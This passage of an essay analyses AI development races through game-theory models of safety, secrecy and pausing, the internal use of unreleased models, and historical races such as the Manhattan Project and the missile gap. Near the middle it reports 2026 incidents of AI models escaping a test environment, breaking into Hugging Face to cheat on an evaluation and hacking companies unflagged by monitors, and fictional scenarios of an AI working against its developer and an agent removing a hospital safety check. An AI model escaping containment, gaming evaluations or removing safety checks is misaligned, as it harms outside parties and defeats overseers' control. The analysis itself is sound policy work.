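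The risk of a disaster gives a leader another reason to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show when a firm with no active rival would stop developing a technology that could cause one. The firm compares the percentage gain in profits from further development with the chance of a disaster. If another month would add 2% to all future profits but carry a 3% chance of ending them, the firm stops. Two competing firms never stop earlier than this firm would, because a more advanced rival makes further development at least as attractive. A leader whose rival has fallen hopelessly behind is therefore closer to the position of the firm with no active rival, which would stop soonest.

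### Joining the leader

A laggard that no longer expects to win can also help the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but the charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

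Such a promise is easiest to keep when enmity is low. Suppose again that B advances 8 points a month, that its AI has a 90% chance of working without a disaster, and that A's has a 50% chance if A does no safety work. A could drop its safety work for a 17% chance of winning, or stop competing and let B win. Letting B win is better for A if enmity is below 0.44. If A's staff could raise the chance that B's AI works from 90% to 95% by joining B, A would prefer to join at any enmity below about 0.58.

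The charter let OpenAI decide whether another project was close enough to AGI and safe enough for OpenAI to help it. A project that thinks it is the safest in the race would rarely find a rival that qualified.

Cooperation can also speed up a race if both sides keep competing. Grossman and Shapiro consider a leader that sells its early results to the follower. The follower no longer has to repeat that work, so the two firms may make more money together. But the sale also brings them level, which is when both work hardest. A joint venture that shares only the early research has the same drawback. OpenAI's promise would avoid this, since the laggard would stop competing before it started helping.

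States could make a similar bargain without merging their projects. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of dangerous technology races, considers a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. Whether it can prevent a race for a very valuable prize depends on how far ahead the leader is.

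### When would two states both pause?

If both sides would rather pause, neither has to give way to the other. Roussel and colleagues calculate when pausing would be in the interest of two states racing to build superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe that applies only if the racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays much the same role as enmity. Each state loses C in a catastrophe.

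Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s the probability that a racing state's AI is safe (0.85), and σ (sigma) the amount of uncertainty about who will win. If the laggard pauses, the leader is willing to pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1.

The first bracket compares the advantage of winning with the extra risk of racing. The second measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. The factor 1 − P is the leader's chance of losing, so the more secure its lead, the less it gains by racing. The laggard's condition is the same but with P in place of 1 − P, which makes it harder to satisfy because a laggard is likely to lose if both states pause.

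The formulas give the following thresholds if the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is fairly low (σ = 0.1). Each is the value C must reach before a state will pause, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

| Position | Pauses if the other does | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when they are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | any value | 1.4 |
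| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If C is 2 and the gap is the one in the table, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage by racing. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. If the laggard catches up, each state is willing to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If C is 5, both states pause while there is a gap, and the pause starts to depend on trust as the laggard catches up. A laggard that catches up is easier to bring into an agreement, but the former leader is no longer willing to pause alone.

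Both states also become more willing to pause if winning matters less or luck matters more. When they are level, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold by about as much, and it also lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

This model has no discouragement effect because racing has no downside for a state unless it wins and its AI fails. A laggard with a 1% chance of winning can raise that chance to about 4% by racing against a state that has paused. It will do so unless a catastrophe is at least four times as bad as winning is good. If racing also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, such a laggard might well give up.

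In the formulas, one state still wins the race safely when both pause, so "pause" means something closer to careful development than to a ban. A moratorium that prevented anyone from winning would be less attractive to the leader, which would have to give up a likely victory. The model is also limited because each state decides only once, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. In a longer race, a state might pause until further safety work was no longer worth the risk of being overtaken.

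### One project's pace and the date of the first AGI

Slowing one project down doesn't necessarily delay AGI. If B advances steadily at 8 points a month, the first AGI arrives in month 6 whether A hurries, keeps to its plan or gives up. Without B, it would have arrived in month 15, so B brings the first AGI forward by almost nine months even though it discourages A.

B might slow down once A had gone. Even if it slowed to 5 points a month from the start, AGI would arrive in month 10, five months earlier than A would have reached it alone.

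A laggard's departure matters more when progress depends on luck. Suppose that each of two projects has a 10% chance of reaching AGI in any month. If both continue, the first success takes about five months on average. If the laggard quits, the expected wait roughly doubles to ten months, unless the remaining project speeds up or hires the laggard's researchers and buys its chips.

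## What changes when the project is secret?

The leader in the Armstrong model sets its safety level based on how close its rival is. Secrecy can hide that information, and the effect depends on which project is secret. If only Project A is secret, it can see B's progress while B has to guess A's. If only B is secret, A has to guess B's progress. If both are secret, each has to guess the other's.

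### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the chance of disaster when both teams hide their capability and when neither does. They add a condition in which no team knows even its own capability. A team can be in this position if it knows how much money and talent it has but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition.

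The figures below are for two teams with enmity 1. A higher maximum capability means that skill matters more and cutting safety matters less.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to assume it has an even chance of winning. Suppose the maximum capability is 2 and both teams have chosen full safety. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. At enmity 1, where a safe victory is worth 1 and a defeat is worth nothing, this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those victories is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster,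 which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team lowers its safety level. If the maximum capability is 1, the same cut raises the chance of winning by 0.01, which outweighs the added risk, and the teams keep cutting until their safety level is 0.5.

A team that knows it is weak risks little by cutting safety, because it will probably lose and its own safety level matters only if it wins. When two teams with enmity 1 cannot see each other, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team still wins, so the result is very dangerous only when both teams are weak. When the teams can see each other, the result is very dangerous whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong.

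Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. If every capability in the range is equally likely, there is a 1% chance that both teams fall in the bottom tenth, but a 19% chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other. This is why openness is riskier than secrecy in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, where even the strongest team isn't very capable, the two conditions happen to tie.

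Lower enmity can make secrecy riskier than openness. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster when both teams hide and 42% when neither does.

### Relief and alarm

Learning a rival's position can affect the leader in two opposite ways, which an average over all possible races hides. The leader may be relieved that the gap is wide or alarmed that it is narrow. The formulas show both effects when we choose particular capabilities, again with enmity 1.

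| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if both hide | Chance of disaster if neither hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 55% | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

A team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it can't see its rival's capability, whether the rival is at 0.1 or 0.8. If it can see the rival's capability, it chooses 0.8 against the weak rival and only 0.1 against the strong one. Whether secrecy makes a race safer therefore depends on what the projects would have learned about each other's capability.

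### What luck does to the comparison

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model has two states, and each state's score, k, is still its capability minus its safety level. State A's chance of winning is

exp(m·k<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(m·k<sub>A</sub>) + exp(m·k<sub>B</sub>)],

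where m is decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into the Armstrong model.

Luck weakens the alarm effect because it reduces how much cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose two states with enmity 1 can see that they are exactly level. When decisiveness is 4, lowering the safety level by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and both states stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5. When decisiveness is 10, the same cut adds 2.5 points, and they stop at 0.2. In general, two level states choose a safety level of 2/(decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

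Solving the open-information model for enmity 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness | States are level | One state is ahead by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 35% |
| No luck | 100% | 20% |

The risk for level states doubles between the first row and the last. When one state is far ahead, decisiveness matters much less. (The middle figure in that column is the highest because a careless laggard still wins about one race in seven, and the leader trims its own safety to keep that chance down.)

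Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6. Below it, the race is safer if the states can see each other's capabilities. A race in which no state knows any capability, including its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own.

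The order switches because luck affects risk in two ways. It makes the race more dangerous by letting a weak, careless state win more often, and safer by reducing the reward for carelessness. States that can see they are close respond strongly to the smaller reward, because a little extra carelessness has the most effect on who wins when the race is close. When states hide their positions, a weak state suspects it is behind and keeps taking risks, and luck gives it a better chance of winning.

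Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, but they expect it to be low in the early stages of research and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. A race to train a larger version of a system that already works would therefore be fairly decisive, and less so if it depended on a missing idea, such as how to give an AI lasting memories. If this is right, openness does the most good early on and becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end.

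Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each state then chooses a lower safety level, because it controls only part of the safety it will depend on if it wins. If enmity is 1 and no state knows any capability, including its own, giving the winner's and the loser's precautions equal weight can halve the safety level each state chooses. This version may suit AI better than the original, since a system can do harm while its makers are still testing it.

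### When only one side hides

Both models treat the two sides alike, so neither covers a race in which one project hides and the other doesn't. The leader's rule in the Armstrong model still gives a rough idea of what a hidden rival could do. Suppose the leader has capability 1, its rival has capability 0.6, and enmity is 1. The rival can see the leader, but the leader has to guess the rival's capability and treats the guess as certain.

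| Leader's guess | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (too high) | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| 0.4 (too low) | 0.6 | Rival | Just over 80% |

If the leader overestimates the rival, it cuts safety work in response to a threat that doesn't exist. If it underestimates the rival, it sets its own safety level high enough that the rival can win by choosing a level just under 0.2. Both mistakes make the race more dangerous than a correct guess would. A leader that knew how uncertain its guess was might choose a safety level in between.

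Projects may not make the two mistakes equally often. A project that fears defeat more than waste has a reason to assume the worst about a rival it can't see, as the United States did about German atomic research and later about Soviet missiles. Neither model includes this bias, because projects in both have beliefs about a rival's likely capability that are correct on average.

If the leader hides its progress, the effect depends on what its rival would have done with the information. A close rival might have cut its own safety work to catch up, so hiding the lead avoids provoking it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two historical examples. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own, whereas the United States hurried its satellite programme after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. They chose these examples to fit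 the model, and South Africa's neighbours may have been unable to race in any case.

The discouragement effect works only on a rival that knows it is far behind. If the leader hides a very long lead, a rival with no hope of winning may therefore stay in the race, spending money and taking risks that it would have avoided had it known how far behind it was.

In both models, the projects also cannot choose how much others know. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation in an August 2023 draft of their paper, because real states can choose what to disclose and can spy on their rivals. A project would presumably reveal its lead if it expected the rival to give up and hide it if it expected the rival to speed up. Rivals might then learn something from a project's decision not to disclose.

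### What secrecy costs the project that hides

The models support only one advantage of secrecy, hiding a lead, and they support it only for some races. The disadvantages for the secret project itself rest mostly on argument rather than on models.

One disadvantage of secrecy is that a project can't easily prove it is holding back. Two sides may each be willing to pause if the other does, but they need a way to check, and a project that pauses in secret gives its rival no reason to follow. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements. Their model doesn't include agreements, so the 33% risk under secrecy and the 42% under openness don't account for this disadvantage. If openness made a pause possible, it could be much safer than secrecy, even in a decisive race.

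Partial disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem. A project could publish its safety methods and hide its capabilities, to reassure its rivals without showing them how close they were. But the rivals would still have to believe that the project used those methods on its best system, and the project couldn't show that without letting somebody see the system.

A secret project also loses outside testers and critics. Its own staff may find the same faults, but they work for the organisation that wants to win, and they have fewer people to tell if their managers disagree. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model a company never releases may never receive the outside testing, auditing and public scrutiny that come with a product launch. Without outside critics, the team may also think its AI is safer than it is,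 and it would then take too little care even if it were very worried about disaster.

The other worry is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards and use it to speed up their own research. Delaney and colleagues are particularly concerned about employees or contractors with access who might steal or misuse a model, perhaps for a foreign government. They doubt that an unreleased model would be any easier for an outsider to steal than a released one, but a wider gap between the two would make the unreleased model a more attractive target.

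None of the models includes theft, but its effect on safety work follows from the leader's rule. A leader that expects a theft to cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.1 before the finish has reason to set its safety level as if its lead were already 0.1. The project can improve its security instead, but this also takes time and staff.

### AI models that companies use before release

AI companies already work in partial secrecy, because they use their best models internally before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch, according to Delaney and colleagues. Outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, though OpenAI may have tested it for longer. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because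 the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

A more recent estimate measures the gap in capability instead of time. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, November 2026) compares Anthropic's internal and public models using a chart by the evaluation group METR. Between late February and late September, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. This shows a persistent gap at one company, but index points don't convert directly into months of lead.

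Competition can widen this gap. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors could use them to speed up their own. Rivals would then have to guess how much a company was holding back, and each would have reason to assume that the others had better models than the ones they had released.

An AI model can affect the outside world even if the company that built it never releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release is not enough to manage AI risk. Such testing suits products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. An AI that helps run a company's research can do damage before it has any customers.

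Several incidents in 2026 confirmed this. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said its models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

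These incidents show that companies protected some internal models less well than public ones, but not that a rival's speed was the cause. Companies have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model would carry out dangerous requests if it refuses them. But this justifies removing refusals more than it justifies leaving a model unmonitored.

Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. He called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents but didn't name one. He also suggested that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models. Outsiders are poorly placed to check this. They learned about these failures after models had broken into other organisations, and a failure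 that stayed inside one company might never have become public.

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were considering a more lasting form of secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones.

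Keeping such models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers. It would do little about a model that deceives its developers, and rivals and the public would know less about the leader's progress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees still feared that executives would put profits first.

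Brinton would close the gap by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He argues that the present lag harms transparency and intensifies the race unnecessarily. His rule would let rivals see roughly where they stood, which in the Emery-Xu model makes a race safer if luck matters a lot and more dangerous if it doesn't. The rule could also tempt a company to release a dangerous model so that its researchers could keep using it.

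Reporting to a regulator is a compromise between secrecy and publication, since the regulator can learn things that rivals can't. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws require companies to follow their plans but set no minimum standard for the plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to tell regulators how they use their models, including any use in developing other models.

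Companies still have a lot of freedom over what to report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories of disclosure: what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safety measures it applies and who makes the decisions. They weigh the risks of disclosing each separately. The distinction matters in a race because the alarm effect comes from learning a rival's capabilities. A company could tell the public who has the authority to shut a model down without revealing how capable the model is.

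### Two scenarios of a decision to stop

Nobody has yet had to decide in public whether to shut down the world's most capable AI with a rival close behind. Two fictional scenarios describe the decision in detail and illustrate how secrecy and a close rival might interact, but they are not evidence of what a real project would do.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that keeps its best models for its own AI research. OpenBrain has promised to share models with a British government institute before deploying them outside the company. Because these models are used only internally, the institute doesn't find out about them. Chinese spies do know about them, and steal one. Later, the company removes some employees who are sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will leak information.

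In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and build a more transparent system with the help of an older model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain continues and one in which it slows down.

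In this story, DeepCent's AIs make its research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's AIs make its research 25 times faster, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. DeepCent therefore won't overtake OpenBrain if both keep going, but it matters to the decision because it could catch up if OpenBrain stopped. A leader can feel pressure from a rival that is losing ground if the safety work the leader needs to do would take longer than its lead.

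Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain continues, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a way humans could remain in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice, but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by putting two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain, which makes each company even less willing to slow down. The companies also need customers and investors, so they release powerful agents sooner. One agent removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. Congress then requires companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for testing.

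When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government is more ready to act. It has a rival company's model examine Agent-4, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The United States can also use the rival's model in place of Agent-4. So although a close race makes OpenBrain less able to stop on its own, it also makes it easier for outsiders to intervene.

This depends on whether the companies are competing for customers. If they cared more about keeping research tools from each other than about winning customers, as Delaney and colleagues fear, a closer race could make them more secretive. A state project with a guaranteed budget would have even less reason to release anything.

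Besides changing how close the rivals are, the 2026 scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the government reacts more competently than in the original story. It treats the extra pressure to cut safety work as minor, because OpenBrain was already spending only 3% of its computing power on alignment in that story and so had less to cut than a project that began with more safety work.

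## What did secret state projects do when they feared a faster rival?

Real governments have faced choices like OpenBrain's. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret because it feared a German one, expanded its missile force because it feared a Soviet one, and raced a secret Soviet programme to the Moon. Files from both sides are now open, so historians can compare what each project believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

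### The Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and several of the physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb were refugees from the Nazis. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started the British programme in 1940. They argued that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Frisch's later explanation that "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea".

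American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton warned in June that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but he assumed that the Germans knew what he knew and might have started earlier. The warning also served his aim of speeding up the American project.

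Germany was then moving in the opposite direction. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, it ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the German Army handed its uranium programme to a civilian research council. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put the programme's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or half a percent of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket.

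Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, a historian of German wartime science, considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began building factories and the war made research in Germany increasingly difficult. Popp and colleagues think the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function, so they had no bomb project that could fall behind. Walker and Popp's group agree that Germany never made the industrial effort that a bomb required.

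Germany also feared a rival. According to Walker, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told political leaders in 1942 that the Americans were probably working on nuclear weapons, and this helped him keep his funding. But the Germans thought a bomb would take an immense effort that they couldn't spare, so they continued the research on a small scale, even though a similar fear led another country to rush to build one.

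The American bomb project sped up mostly by spending more money. Ord calculates that it spent more than 100 times as much in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. It pursued several methods of making bomb material at once instead of waiting to see which worked best. A project with a smaller budget would have had to save time in other ways.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

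In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere could burn. This is the closest historical parallel to the disaster in the Armstrong model, because the fire would have killed everyone regardless of who built the bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, travelled from California to discuss the danger with Compton. Compton, who had warned in June that Germany might be a year ahead, later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the model's terms, his enmity was below 1, meaning that he dreaded a German victory less than the disaster.

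The physicists compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the loss is always greater, the fire goes out. In a Scientific American interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that his objections quickly convinced Teller, and that Emil Konopinski later studied the problem in detail. In a secret 1946 report, Konopinski, Teller and a colleague found that the losses always exceeded the gains, but they still called for further work.

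Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay the bomb, but Bethe and Ord describe only further calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that Albert Einstein wrote in a letter to President Roosevelt that he "would have done nothing" had he known that Germany would fail. Ord traces the remark to Newsweek in March 1947, almost two years after Roosevelt's death.

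The project checked for a catastrophe despite its fear of Germany, but the check was incomplete. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that when the first bomb exploded, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Compton recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer in 1942 that experiments would be necessary. Oak Ridge National Laboratory didn't build an accelerator for them until the early 1950s, and the results showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. It isn't clear whether the project skipped the measurements to save time or because the calculations seemed good enough.

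Secrecy also weakened the check. Ord notes that no outside scientist reviewed the calculations, and that the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb. Similar experts later made a serious mistake despite having more time and knowledge. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord suggests that a second team could have analysed the ignition problem independently, which would have provided some of the benefits of outside review without publication.

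### What the Allies did when the German threat faded

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that the evidence was indirect and that he couldn't yet disregard the danger. Spies had found no bomb project, but they might have missed one.

German scientific journals supported what the British spies had reported. Popp and colleagues count about 500 wartime papers on nuclear physics and cosmic radiation, many by scientists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied the German literature for the first few years of the war and found it reassuring. But when Oppenheimer read a German paper on uranium in 1944, he warned that the apparent ignorance in it might be deliberate deception. Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was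 building a bomb because prominent American scientists had stopped publishing.

The Alsos mission was an Allied team that followed the advancing armies to investigate German science. In November 1944, it found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later called the evidence "irrefutable", as quoted in a U.S. Army article on the mission. Wellerstein finds that Goudsmit was less certain at the time, and that Groves remained unconvinced until the following spring. Wellerstein adds that the remaining doubt was convenient for Groves, because even a small chance of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

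The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when it became clear that there was no race with Germany. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from an essay he published in 1985, he describes the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Many wanted to know whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

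The project's leaders had also found new purposes for the bomb. Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Popp and colleagues emphasise that by 1944 the project was too large to stop.

Secrecy made Rotblat's departure less likely to influence anyone, because colleagues who shared his doubts would not have learned that he left over them. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Their chief admitted that the file against him was worthless but still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland.

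Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. The test still had a deadline, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. According to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, Truman delayed the conference until mid-July, hoping that the project would have shown by then that the bomb worked.

Carr (2021) identifies politics, security and safety as the competing priorities behind the test's timetable in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. These priorities conflicted over the weather, since rain could bring concentrated radioactive fallout down on people nearby. *Testing the Bomb*, published by the New Mexico college CNM, explains that the project's forecaster had recommended 18–21 July, with 12–14 July as second best. The project chose 16 July. When a storm arrived that night, the team delayed the test by about an hour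 and a half instead of waiting for the better dates.

The project took precautions. Carr describes a detachment of 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, ready to evacuate nearby residents. But *Los Alamos*, a history of the wartime laboratory, dates the first serious warning about fallout to only six months before the test. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose. Fallout reached ranches and homes, but the soldiers evacuated nobody.

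The timing of the Trinity test is better evidence of a trade between safety and speed than the question of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project was still hurrying when it ran the test, even though Germany, the rival that had first prompted the hurry, had already surrendered.

The project also helped a different rival, because Soviet agents obtained detailed designs from inside it. Ord cites estimates that this brought the Soviet bomb forward by one or two years. He still thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the Allies knew, because a German monopoly would have been so dangerous. That argument defends starting the project in 1942, but not continuing it unchanged after November 1944.

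### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. In October, it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American ICBM didn't fly its full range until November 1958. Meanwhile, a secret report to President Eisenhower warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

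Declassified National Intelligence Estimates show how the expected Soviet force shrank as the evidence improved.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | About 4 |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, so it was ahead by roughly ten to one.

The analysts had made much the same mistake as Compton. They knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want to produce it. But the first Soviet ICBM was enormous, slow to fuel and dependent on vulnerable launch pads, and Khrushchev decided to build only a few while his engineers developed something better. In June 1961, Army and Navy intelligence thought the Soviets had only a few, while Air Force intelligence argued for a higher number than the one in the table. The Air Force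 would operate most of the American missiles built in response.

Secrecy on both sides prolonged the mistake. Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had, so the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead when it was behind. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no large deployment, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union and he didn't want to reveal the flights. He therefore did not fully answer John F. Kennedy in public when Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Photographs from the first spy satellites, which began returning film that August, eventually settled the question.

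The fear led the United States to expand its missile and submarine programmes and to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey as a stopgap. The Air Force built bases for its Atlas missile while it was still testing the missile. In 1963 and 1964, accidents during fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos, and by 1965 the Air Force had retired the whole force. But fear of a missile gap can't fully explain this haste, because the Air Force had decided several years before Sputnik to build and test at the same time.

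The American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out not to exist. In October 1961, a senior defence official publicly described the American advantage, so Khrushchev knew that his bluff had failed. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. He described the build-up as insurance against what the Soviet Union might do later. Congress and the Air Force had also pressed for a large force.

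Khrushchev now faced a real missile gap, and in 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think one of his motives was to narrow the gap quickly and cheaply, a gamble like those that losing competitors take. It nearly caused a nuclear war. After it failed, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its ICBM force and passed the American total around the end of the decade. Earlier American fears of a Soviet lead that did not exist had helped to cause this buildup.

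### The race to the Moon

Sputnik also started a race for prestige. Apollo, the American Moon programme, was public, but the Soviet programme was secret, so the Americans had to guess how fast their rival was moving.

After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his advisers for a space contest that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. The Soviet lead in existing rockets would therefore matter less. A project that is losing one race can sometimes choose a longer one to gain time to catch up.

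Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon in May 1961, but the Soviet government didn't approve its own landing programme until August 1964. For more than three years, the United States was racing a rival that hadn't committed to going. The Soviet effort then suffered from competing design teams and a shortage of money, but unlike the German bomb and the missile gap, it did become a serious competitor.

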